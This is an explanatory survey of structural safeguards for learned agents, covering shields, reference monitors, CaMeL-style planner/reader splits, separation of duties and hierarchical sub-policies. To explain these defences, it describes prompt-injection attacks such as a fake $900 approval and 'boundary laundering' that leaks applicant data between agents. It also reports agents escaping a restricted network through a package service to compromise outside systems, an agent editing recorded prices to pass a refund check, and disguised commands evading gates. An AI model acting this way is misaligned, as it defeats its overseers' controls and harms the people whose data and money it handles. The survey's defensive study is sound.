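# Structural constraints that make learned agent policies safer: specialised modules, hierarchy, restricted transitions, commitment limits and redundancy

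## What a learned policy is and where it can be constrained

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. Engineers write this rule by hand for lifts and thermostats. A learned policy instead comes from training, in which a program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often billions of them, until the network's choices score well on examples or in trial runs. Learned policies now steer robots and, in agents built on language models, answer customers and move money. Nobody can inspect a learned policy well enough to predict what it will do in every situation.

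In response, designers have added structure by dividing a policy into parts or putting fixed software around it, to prevent certain bad outcomes even when the policy chooses badly. The ideas come from reinforcement learning, control engineering and computer security, which use some terms differently. In computer security, for instance, "policy" means the set of rules that a guard enforces. The formal-methods term for such rules is "specification", which avoids confusion with a learned policy.

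### States, actions and traces

The standard model of an agent acting in an environment is the Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a set of states S, an initial state, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action, P gives the probability of each possible next state, and R gives a numerical reward. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a function that assigns an action to each state, and training searches for one with a high expected return, Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

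A car fits this easily. Its state holds position, speed and nearby traffic, its actions are steering and braking, and physics supplies P.

A language-model agent can also be described in these terms, with some adjustment. It runs a model in a loop and acts through tool calls, which ask outside software to do something, such as send an email. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of customer-service agents in regulated industries, defines the whole job this way. The state consists of the company's records, the customer's private facts, the conversation history and any drafts awaiting confirmation. An action is either a message to the customer or a permitted tool call. Because the agent sees only messages and tool results, the job is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, and the policy has to choose actions based on the history of what the agent has seen. Robots with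 language interfaces also need a partially observable model. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) includes the physical world in the hidden state and defines each action as a reply with or without a tool call.

Alshiekh and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, which is hard to apply to an agent that issues refunds. Each refund has an amount and a recipient, so there is no short list of possible refunds, and any rule about them has to refer to the data inside the action.

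A trace is the step-by-step record of what the agent observed and did in one run. Nearly all the claims below are about traces.

### The refund agent

A shop might use an agent to read customer messages, check orders and issue refunds. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker suggests limiting such an agent to one refund per order, for no more than the original purchase price. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) give the example of a third rule, that refunds above $50 need approval. The agent might break these rules by misreading a case, or by acting on a message stating that the manager has already approved $900. Security researchers call the second problem prompt injection, where text that arrives as data works as an instruction.

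Five kinds of structure could constrain this agent. The shop could split it into specialised modules, so that the model that reads customer messages has no refund tool and the model with the refund tool never receives the raw messages. In a hierarchy, a planner would order the subtasks and assign each to a separate learned sub-policy. Restricted transitions would block certain actions in certain states, such as any refund before the system has found a paid order. A commitment limit would cap what the agent can give away, for example at $50 per refund and $2,000 per day. Redundancy would require two separately built checkers to agree before a large refund went out.

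### Three places to act

The shop can intervene in training, in the choice of actions open to the policy, or between a proposed action and its execution.

Training can make agents much safer. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Hong and colleagues found that upgrading from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%, which is still high. Safety training can also backfire. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes a model trained to reject injected instructions that deleted user accounts in 78% of attacks phrased as a quality-assurance demonstration, while the base model without that training refused. This is a position paper and the example suits its argument, but it does show that a high score on known attacks need not carry over to new wording. Prompt instructions are grouped with training here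 because the model processes them together with everything else it reads and can fail to follow them.

A designer can limit what a policy can propose by shrinking its action set. An agent with no refund tool, for example, can't issue a refund, whatever it writes. Alshiekh and colleagues do this for reinforcement learners with a shield, a component that gives the learner a list of safe actions at each step.

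A limit on execution leaves the policy free to propose anything. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle. A monitor suspends the tool call and computes the state the call would lead to. If that state breaks a rule, the monitor blocks the call and returns an explanation, so that the agent can try something else; otherwise the call goes through. For the shop, a gateway in front of the payment system would compare each refund with the order. Brooker wants both kinds of limit, on which tools the agent can reach and on what each call may do. (Brooker works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, which sells such a gateway.)

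Only these last two kinds of limit can hold regardless of what the policy has learned. A result about training applies to one policy on inputs similar to those tested, and is expressed as a rate. But if a gateway rejects every refund above the purchase price, no policy can issue one. This guarantee doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it survives retraining, manipulation and goals that nobody intended. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives the general form. A designer picks a set of acceptable states and requires that every state reachable under *any* policy the agent may generate is in that set.

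That generality disappears if the gateway is a learned model. Hong and colleagues distinguish neural guardrails, in which a second model judges the first, from symbolic ones, which apply a fixed rule. A neural guardrail lowers the rate of bad actions but sometimes fails.

A constraint also secures only the steps it governs. In the standard setting of *CXBench*, the agent has no tool for submitting a case. It prepares a draft, the customer confirms it, and the surrounding software submits it if the details match. Across 840 runs with seven models, 69% reached the right outcome but only 14% also followed the required process, because agents skipped other duties such as giving legally required notices. Yu and colleagues then compared this setting with one in which the model GPT-5.4 could submit cases itself. The share of runs passing both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, but nearly all of the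 fall came from checks on the submission step. Without those checks, the share was 18.3%, too close to 20.8% to show that the constraint affected the other steps. A language model did part of the grading and matched an expert on 88% of the traces used to develop the grader, so the percentages are approximate. Fixed checks alone still caught 137 of the 466 runs that reached the right outcome by a wrong process.

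So training keeps its place. An agent that respects every cap can still refund the wrong people $49 at a time.

### Specifications and safety properties

A specification states precisely which traces are allowed. Mathematically, it is a set of traces, and a system meets the specification if every trace the system can produce is in that set.

Most specifications that a gateway can enforce are safety properties. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definition still in use. A property P is a *safety property* if every infinite trace that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P. "No refund exceeds the purchase price" is a safety property because nothing that happens after an excessive refund can undo the violation. A property is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning can be continued into a trace that satisfies it. "Every customer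 eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property because an answer can still come, however long the customer has waited. The paper also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a gate can enforce only safety properties if it must decide before an irreversible action and without interfering with runs that follow the rules. Ray's example of a rule such a gate cannot enforce is that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The gate cannot recall a payment once it has gone out, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run in which the confirmation would have come.

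Safety properties can span many steps. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. They also describe a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge, so a check that detects only the violation itself would come too late. Preventing such a violation requires an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment used to compute the point of no return, whereas enforcing a refund cap requires only a running total.

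Writing the specification is often the harder part. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 85% contain no requirement precise enough to verify. Many only give instructions such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining unsafe. In three benchmarks they analysed closely, fixed rules could enforce 74% of the precise requirements. All three cover bounded jobs with a known list of tools, and the share is probably lower for an agent that can use a whole computer.

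### Required and permitted behaviour

An agent that refuses every request never issues a wrong refund. It satisfies each of the shop's safety properties, and it is useless. A specification therefore needs a lower bound as well as an upper one, which *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) writes as a pair of inclusions:

Required ⊆ Possible ⊆ Permitted

The middle term is the set of traces the whole system can produce. The right-hand inclusion is the familiar prohibition. The left-hand one requires the system to be *able* to produce certain traces, such as one in which a customer returns a faulty kettle and gets a refund. Kim Larsen's modal transition systems, a specification formalism from 1990, apply the same idea to each step. *Modal Interface Automata* (2013) explains that "must" transitions mark required behaviour, "may" transitions mark allowed behaviour, and a missing transition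 is forbidden.

The lower bound makes the kettle refund possible but does not guarantee it in a given case. A guarantee would need assumptions about progress and about the outside world, since the customer may never send the order number.

Li and Zhao make the same point about authority. They treat refusal as the limiting case in which the agent's permitted scope is empty, so they score competence (whether the agent did the task) separately from restraint (whether it stayed within the authority the user granted). A single score for refusing bad requests and accepting good ones would not reveal that an agent had completed a task with far more access than it needed.

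Ray tested language models as gates that judged whether a proposed call was an attack, with an agent running 949 episodes under each condition. The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 4.7% of episodes to 0.4%, but it also stopped 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter gate stopped 12% of calls and left attacks at 3.2%, a reduction that was not statistically significant. By contrast, Hong and colleagues report that task completion held steady or rose under symbolic checks. The most likely explanation is that symbolic checks are more precise. A model guessing at bad intent will block some legitimate refunds that a rule comparing the refund with the price would allow.

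### The trusted part and the reference monitor

Every guarantee of this sort depends on fixed software and hardware, separate from the learned model, that must be correct for the guarantee to hold whatever the policy does. Security engineers call this the trusted computing base.

The idea of a check that nothing can bypass is older than these agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined computers shared by people with different security clearances. It assumed a malicious user who could run arbitrary programs, and proposed a *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt to reach a program, file or device with a list of what that user may do. The study required this mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

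Anderson showed how a real system failed these requirements. On a Honeywell machine of the time, hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism did not help, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

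The same scheme works when a learned policy takes the place of the malicious user. In *Kairos* (2026), a system that confines language-model agents, the trusted parts are the isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer. If those three work and the agent has no other channel to the outside, every effect goes through the monitor, and none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it. The monitor cannot be a paragraph in the prompt because, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out, a rule placed there reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it should control.

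In practice, systems often fail to meet the requirement that the check always runs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an incident during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, when some model-level safeguards were off. OpenAI's agents got out of their restricted network and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Direct connections were blocked, but the agents could still use a shared service for downloading software packages, which could send requests to the internet on their behalf. The network rule was sound, but nothing checked the path through the package service.

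The refund agent has a less obvious version of the same weakness. Its gateway checks each refund against the purchase price in the order database, so the database belongs to the trusted part too. If another of the agent's tools can edit orders, the agent can raise the recorded price and then issue a refund that passes the check.

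## Dividing an agent into specialised modules

The refund agent could get around its gateway because it had tools for both editing orders and paying refunds. The shop can instead give each tool to a different module, a part of the agent with its own inputs and tools, often a separate run of a language model. The module that pays refunds then cannot directly change the price that the gateway checks. It might still get the other module to change the price, so the shop also needs rules about what modules may pass to one another.

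### Drexler's services model

The best-known case for building AI out of limited parts predates today's language-model agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single agent with far-reaching goals of its own. He expected a growing collection of services instead, which he called "comprehensive AI services", each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. A translation service, for example, takes in text, returns a translation and stops. It may need to know a great deal about history or chemistry, but nothing in the task rewards planning beyond the current document. Other services would design, train and test new ones, so no deployed system would have to rewrite itself.

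Drexler gave several reasons why such a collection should be easier to control. A component can't pass on information it never received, even if nobody can read the signals that components exchange. Developers can test a component by itself and reuse it once it has proved reliable. They can also have one service propose a design and others look for faults in it, and a component that works as a fixed function can't collude with the services that check its work. Training that penalises wasted computation should also remove abilities the task doesn't need.

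The limit on information is the strongest of these because, like the refund cap, it holds regardless of what a component has learned. The claim about stripped-out abilities is only a prediction about training, and it has held up poorly, since companies now routinely use one very broad model for narrow jobs.

Drexler also warned that people could use advanced services to do deliberate harm, or to build the dangerous general agents that the services were supposed to make unnecessary. Bounded services might also behave together like an agent that nobody designed, and Drexler thought how to avoid that needed further study.

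### The case for general agents

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed these ideas with Drexler, replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do everything. He disagreed about what would come next, arguing that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually and that weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

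One problem is that many tasks don't divide cleanly. To write the essay, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and it was unclear how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Requiring modules to have roles that people can understand also rules out better structures that training might otherwise find. Different services may also need many of the same abilities. Merging them then takes fewer resources, and a merged system that picks up new tasks quickly avoids retraining.

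Ngo also worried about whatever coordinates the services. An overseer that can combine modules for any new task needs broad knowledge and the ability to plan far ahead, so it may be the kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Commercial pressure makes this more likely. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's advice or another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep one, and may give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

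Language models soon supported the point about shared abilities. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that the report had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Barnett had understood the report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for every job. Looking back after the release of GPT-4, Drexler accepted much of this. Drexler had assumed specialised systems, but a single model could now translate, summarise and write code, and general agents looked easier to build than he had thought. However, he pointed out that a general model can fill a narrow role, and he still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be safer or more valuable than a set of focused ones.

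The services model has done fairly well as a forecast. The newsletter Import AI (2026) credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as a set of interacting services. It is less clear whether services can keep up with general agents. In *How and why to read Drexler on AI* (January 2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt lists among Drexler's ideas the possibility that coordinated small models may beat large ones on narrow tasks, but this isn't a measured result.

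In one direct test, dividing an agent did not make it clearly less capable. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection that covers office work, banking, messaging and travel. They split each set of tools among two to four sub-agents under a coordinating agent. Five models averaged 71.7% success on the divided version and 71.0% on the original, with no clear difference for any single model. These tasks are fairly short, though, with tools that fall into obvious groups, and Ngo's essay would be a harder test.

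Every sub-agent in that experiment ran the same general model, so each knew as much as the undivided agent but had fewer tools. This version of Drexler's proposal remains viable with language models because it limits a module's authority without limiting its knowledge.

### What division buys

An agent's authority is the set of effects it can bring about through its tools. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested dividing this authority so that no single agent had access to all the tools. The test used 649 prompt-injection attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5 mini. Dividing the tools between isolated agents cut the success rate to 0.31% (two attacks). Putting messages into a fixed data format, without dividing the tools, cut it to 14.18%. With both measures, no attack succeeded. Because the attacks were selected for beating a single agent, they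 are a weak test of a design with several. The gap between dividing the tools and formatting the messages is therefore more informative than the drop from 100%.

Division also reduces the amount of testing needed, though by less than Drexler hoped. If every module runs the same general model, testers still face the same enormous network, but they have a narrower range of inputs and actions to cover. In the banking part of the divided AgentDojo, one sub-agent's only tool reads files. That sub-agent can return misleading text but can't move money, so testers can concentrate on the text.

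The last benefit is that each decision is made in a known module. If the shop pays a wrong refund, its staff can check whether the reading module misreported the customer's message, the planner picked the wrong step or the order database held the wrong price. Calls between modules can also reveal problems. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food deliveries should set off an alarm if it starts calling a service for synthesising poisons.

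### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The most carefully studied division separates planning from reading. The programmer Simon Willison proposed it in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern (LLM stands for large language model). One model sees only trusted instructions and decides what to do. Another reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turned the pattern into working software. For the refund agent it would go like this:

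1. The planning model receives the shop's instruction to handle a return request, along with a description of each tool. It does not receive the customer's message.
2. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions. For example, the program might fetch the message, find the order, check that the customer has paid, and refund the purchase price if the item is faulty.
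3. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. It stores the customer's message under a name, such as `message`, which the program can use although the planning model never sees the contents.
4. When the program needs to know what the message means, the interpreter sends it to the reading model with a question, such as which order it concerns. The interpreter stores the answer under a name as well.
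5. Before each tool call, the interpreter looks up where the data in the call came from and applies the shop's rules. One rule might forbid sending private data to anyone not entitled to see it.

A message claiming that the manager has approved $900 can now affect only the reading model's answers. The program contains no step for paying an arbitrary sum, and the reading model can't add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the choice and order of tool calls follow a plan based only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. It holds however easily the reading model is misled, provided that the interpreter works and the shop has correctly labelled which sources it trusts, so the interpreter and the labels belong to the trusted part of the system.

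Even with this property, a customer can lie about a fault, and if the reading model classifies the lie as true, the program takes the branch that pays the refund. Untrusted text can still affect which of the planner's branches runs, which is one reason the shop still needs its cap.

Private data can also leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example in which a plan gives the reading model both a user's private notes and a stranger's email, asks for a reply and sends it. The reading model may copy the notes into the reply, which leaks them to the stranger even though no tool call has changed. The remedy is to tag each piece of data with its source and check the tags before sending, as in step 5.

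Tags can also miss data that affects a value without being copied into it. For example, a program might set a flag to "yes" unless the customer's message contains a certain word. The flag holds no text from the message, so a tracker that follows only copied data will label it trusted, even though the customer controlled its value. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* notes that tags of this kind are not enough for every plan, and CaMeL's interpreter misses some of these indirect dependencies.

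### Secure modules in an insecure whole

CaMeL protects a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked what happens when several agents, each protected in this way, work together. They studied systems arranged as a tree. The user talks only to the agent at the top, and every other agent takes requests from the agent above it, which it treats as its user. (An agent at the top that hands out work is also a planner in a hierarchy.)

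Their first experiment had a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running GPT-5.2 under CaMeL. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data elsewhere as well. This instruction did not change the database agent's or the coordinator's plan. But the coordinator's program put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as a trusted instruction, and the applicants' data went to an outside address. The system as a whole had acted on untrusted text, even though each agent kept to a plan based on what it took to be trusted input. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

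They also proved that the problem is general. Any tree of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents are flexible enough that some instruction will make an agent call a tool and use the result in a later call. This holds even if every agent in the tree has control-flow integrity on its own. The proof relies on the fact that the agent with the untrusted tool must have another agent above or below it.

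- If there is an agent below, some instruction makes the first agent read the untrusted data and include it in a request to the lower one.
- If there is an agent above, some instruction makes the upper agent receive the data and include it in its next request to the same agent.

In both cases an agent ends up with a plan that depends on untrusted data. The theorem shows that some instruction creates this vulnerability, but most everyday requests may never do so. Protecting agents individually still works against attacks that need to change the plan of an agent that reads the data directly. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried one such attack five times and it failed each time, though five trials is very few.

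### Carrying provenance between agents

The repair, called multi-CaMeL, gives every request between agents two separate fields. One holds the written instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The other holds named pieces of data, which that model can refer to but not see. The interpreter rejects any request whose written instruction depends on the output of a tool. It also keeps a record of where each piece of data came from (its provenance) attached as the data moves between agents, so a rule about private data applies everywhere.

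The first of these checks is enough to restore control-flow integrity, because each agent's plan then depends only on a trusted instruction. Replacing each call to another agent with that agent's own plan, from the top of the tree down, produces one large plan that depends only on trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which of the plan's branches runs.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on their divided version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and level of protection. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

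| Model | No split | Each agent split | Split with provenance carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The average of 12.9% describes none of these models well, because two were very vulnerable to these attacks and three hardly at all. Flash Lite is the weakest of the five and completed only 28% of the tasks when it wasn't under attack, so its low rate may partly reflect an inability to carry out the attacker's task. GPT-5.5's rate of zero doesn't show that it is immune, since the attacks were fixed in advance and a large public competition found successful attacks on every frontier model it tested.

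The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is small, about nine attacks out of 4,745. But every one of those attacks was a case of boundary laundering, the kind of failure that the theory predicted would remain and that multi-CaMeL is designed to rule out. This correct prediction is better evidence for the design than the 0.0% result, which for each model is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%.

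Multi-CaMeL builds on CaMeL's interpreter, so it misses the same indirect dependencies. The experiments ran without any rules about private data, so the rates measure changed plans, not leaks. The proof covers only agents arranged in a tree, whereas agents that share a memory or message each other freely have no single boundary to guard.

### What the split costs

A planner that can't see the data has to guess what it will need. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how this affects performance on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinator passes industrial maintenance questions to four specialist agents. They used 112 tasks, after removing 29 that were impossible because the data did not exist. Splitting each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Carrying provenance lowered it by another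 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the strongest two.

So splitting the agents causes nearly all of the lost usefulness, and stronger models lose less, presumably because they write better plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss for the strongest models modest, but a loss of about 14 points would still put off many businesses. The pattern on the divided AgentDojo was similar but less regular, and Fable 5's figures there are hard to interpret because it often refused harmless tasks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained the most protection from the split, also lost much more usefulness than the two strongest models.

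Most of the lost tasks failed because they needed an extra step that became clear only after a tool had returned its data. An ordinary agent would make another call, but a split agent can only follow branches already in its program. In a less obvious failure, a sub-agent couldn't find the exact machine or dates requested and returned data for something close. The coordinator's program, written before the answer arrived, carried on as if the data were right. In the shop, the same failure could lead to a refund for the customer's previous order.

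Agents complete fewer tasks when their modules are separated more strictly. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on repairing software from users' bug reports, some of which contained planted instructions. The undivided agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs and followed 97.0% of the planted instructions. Both figures fell to zero when the acting model received nothing from the model that read the reports, since the acting model had no information about what was broken. In the same paper, CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 30.9% of tasks on the original AgentDojo, compared with 61.9% without protection. Hu and colleagues had reduced the number of retries to save computation, but CaMeL's original paper also reported only about 35%.

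Hu and colleagues' own design relaxes the separation. The reading model follows the acting model's work and sends it short hints about the next step, each limited to 100 or 200 characters, and a separate check screens each hint for planted instructions. With hints, the software agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs and obeyed none of the planted instructions. But the acting model is still reading untrusted text, so the design gives up control-flow integrity. Its safety depends on attackers being unable to fit a successful attack into so few characters, and Hu and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee. The tests also used only fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the design.

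### Separating proposal from approval

All of these splits protect the planner from other people's text, but they don't stop it from choosing a harmful action when nothing in its input is suspicious. In CaMeL, the planner decides every tool call, so it resembles the overseer that Ngo worried about.

Accountants have long separated duties among people, so that whoever requests a payment can't also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this to agents that run commands on a computer, and assumes that the agent itself is the adversary. The design has four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate, which is fixed code with 17 rules, allows the action, denies it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log afterwards. The planner can submit an action as a structured record that names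 the operation and the files involved, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command. Each approval works once and applies only to the exact file contents the gate checked.

Jing wrote 313 test cases to measure this: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 dangerous actions disguised to evade the rules, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing rule file. The main result, a fall in successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, covers only the 117 disguised actions that could run. With no protection, 115 of them succeeded. A simple gate that checked the text of commands reduced this to 51, and the full set of roles reduced it to 36. Adding a sandbox, an operating-system restriction on which files a program can change, reduced it to 9.

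The sandbox therefore accounts for 27 of the 106 attacks stopped, about a quarter, and it stopped three quarters of the attacks that had got past everything else. Its share would probably be larger if it came first. In a separate experiment, Jing ran 88 of the commands on a real system with and without the sandbox, and 45 that the sandbox had blocked went through without it. Jing acknowledges that this cuts against the paper's framing, since a sandbox is not a division of roles.

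However, the full system also refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%). All six refusals came from the sandbox, which allowed changes in fewer places than the gate did, so better-matched settings might remove some of them. The initial count was 11, but Jing removed five after finding that the simulated sandbox had wrongly treated file reads as changes.

For comparison, Jing gave three language models a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action, and had them judge 150 of the cases five times each. Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8% of the disguised actions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. The models almost never blocked ordinary tasks. These figures probably make prompting look worse than it is, because Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would approve its own request. A model that followed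 the prompt and asked first therefore still failed. Jing scored the gate the same way, but the prompt mainly told the models to ask. The models were also inconsistent, which the scoring rule doesn't explain as easily. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, they gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

The 7.7% also needs some care because it comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant commands in the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect, but none of them was among the five that the simulation had predicted, so the close match in the totals is largely luck. One of the five commands that had an effect deleted a file that the sandbox should have protected. The system also had a "false allow" rate of 23.0%, which is consistent with 17 of the 74 openly dangerous actions, though some of those 17 may have been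 requests for confirmation. Jing, the sole author, designed both the system and the test and ran everything on one Windows computer.

The defects Jing found may be more useful to know about than the percentages. The system is only 1,635 lines of code, short enough for one person to read, yet it had four defects that no design review had caught. One let an agent reuse an old approval. Another let a file run even if its contents had changed since it was approved. Checking the contents just before execution raised the share of approval attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Jing found these defects only by running tests that could do real damage, including one that deleted a decoy file.

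If a second language model replaced Jing's fixed gate, agents could approve one another's requests, which would defeat the purpose of separating them. Jing's tests did not cover colluding agents.

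## Hierarchical control: a planner above learned sub-policies

An agent divided into modules needs a way to decide which module acts next. In a hierarchy, a planner decides, giving each subtask to a sub-policy trained only for that subtask. If designers know how often each sub-policy succeeds, they can calculate how often the whole task will succeed.

### Layered robots and options

Engineers built robot controllers in layers long before they trained them. In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks described a design in which the lowest layer kept the robot away from objects, the next made it wander and a third made it explore. Every layer read the sensors and ran all the time, and a higher layer could override a lower one by suppressing its signals. Brooks built and debugged the bottom layer before adding the next, so the robot could avoid obstacles before it could wander or explore. The design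 had no central planner, and engineers wrote each layer by hand. It also gave no guarantee against collisions, since a higher layer could suppress the one that avoided them.

In reinforcement learning, the usual building block for a hierarchy is the *option*, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option is a policy together with rules for where it may start and when it stops. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, use a version with four parts, c = (I, F, T, π):

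- I, the entry conditions, is the set of states from which the sub-policy may start.
- F, the exit conditions, is the set of states that count as finishing the subtask.
- T, the time horizon, is the largest number of steps allowed.
- π is the policy that chooses the actions in between.

For a robot crossing a room, the set I might be the positions near one door and F the positions near another. The sub-policy succeeds if the robot reaches F within T steps. The system also needs a way to detect that the robot has arrived, which Neary and colleagues assume exists.

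### Planning with success rates

Neary, Verginis and colleagues introduced the framework in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021). The 2023 version added a full proof, policies that work from camera images, and tests on new tasks.

Designers write down the entry and exit conditions of each sub-policy before training any of them. These conditions determine a high-level model, a small Markov decision process. Each state in this model is a group of real states from which exactly the same sub-policies can start, and the goal forms its own group. Each action is a sub-policy. Choosing sub-policy c leads to the group containing its exit states with probability p_c, and to a failure state with probability 1 − p_c. A plan is a rule for choosing the next sub-policy in each group.

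The planner has to know which sub-policies it can call next, wherever exactly the last one stopped. Neary and colleagues therefore require the sub-policies to be *composable*. For every pair i and j, one of two things must hold:

F_i ⊆ I_j or F_i ∩ I_j = ∅

So either every exit state of sub-policy i is a valid start state for sub-policy j, or none is. If a robot could start climbing the stairs from only half the places where it might stop after crossing the hall, the high-level model could not represent whether the robot could climb the stairs next.

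The main theorem assumes that each sub-policy c reaches its exit conditions in time with probability at least p_c from *every* one of its entry states. Then, for any plan:

P(real system reaches the goal) ≥ P(high-level model reaches its goal)

The proof follows one sequence of sub-policies at a time. In the high-level model, the probability of a sequence is the product of the plan's choice probabilities and the sub-policies' stated success probabilities p_c. In the real environment, the first sub-policy reaches its exit set with at least its stated probability. Composability makes any state in that set a valid start for the second sub-policy, so it also succeeds with at least its stated probability, and the same holds for each later sub-policy until the goal. Different sequences correspond to different real runs, so their probabilities add, and the total probability of reaching the goal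 is at least as high in the real environment as in the model.

Developers can use this result without understanding the neural networks. But unlike a refund cap, the guarantee depends on what the sub-policies have learned, so developers who retrain a sub-policy have to measure it again. The theorem also limits only harm that counts as failure, and such harm can still occur at up to the permitted failure rate.

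### Setting and revising the targets

Given an overall target, an optimiser computes a target success rate for each subtask. It searches for the rates with the smallest sum that still allow some plan to meet the overall target.

Suppose the refund agent has three sub-policies, which find the order, judge the claim and issue the refund. The shop wants 95% of valid requests to end in the right refund. All three steps must succeed, so their success rates must satisfy p₁p₂p₃ ≥ 0.95. The sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ is smallest when the rates are equal, at 0.95^(1/3) ≈ 0.983 each. Each step then fails about once in 60 attempts, and the whole task fails once in 20.

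If the sub-policy that judges claims reaches a success rate of only 0.96 after all its training, the success rates of the other two must have a product of at least 0.95/0.96 ≈ 0.990. Each then needs about 0.995, which lowers its allowed failure rate from 1.7% to 0.5%. If judging claims reaches only 0.94, the whole task can't succeed more than 94% of the time even when the other two steps are perfect, so no plan that always includes that step can meet the 95% target. The shop then needs another route, such as passing claims to a person.

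Neary and colleagues automate this reasoning in a loop:

1. Calculate a target for each sub-policy.
2. Train the one furthest below its target for a fixed number of steps.
3. Run it many times to estimate its success rate.
4. Make that estimate the minimum for its future targets, since the sub-policy already achieves it. If the sub-policy has used up its training budget, make the estimate the maximum as well.
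5. Recalculate, and stop when a plan meets the overall target or when no possible set of targets would.

### The labyrinth experiments

Neary and colleagues tested the loop on a simulated labyrinth, which the agent had to cross with probability at least 0.95. Some rooms contained lava, and touching it counted as failure. The labyrinth had 1,600 states, and each action had a 10% chance of turning into a different action. The agent had twelve sub-policies, each for getting from one doorway to another.

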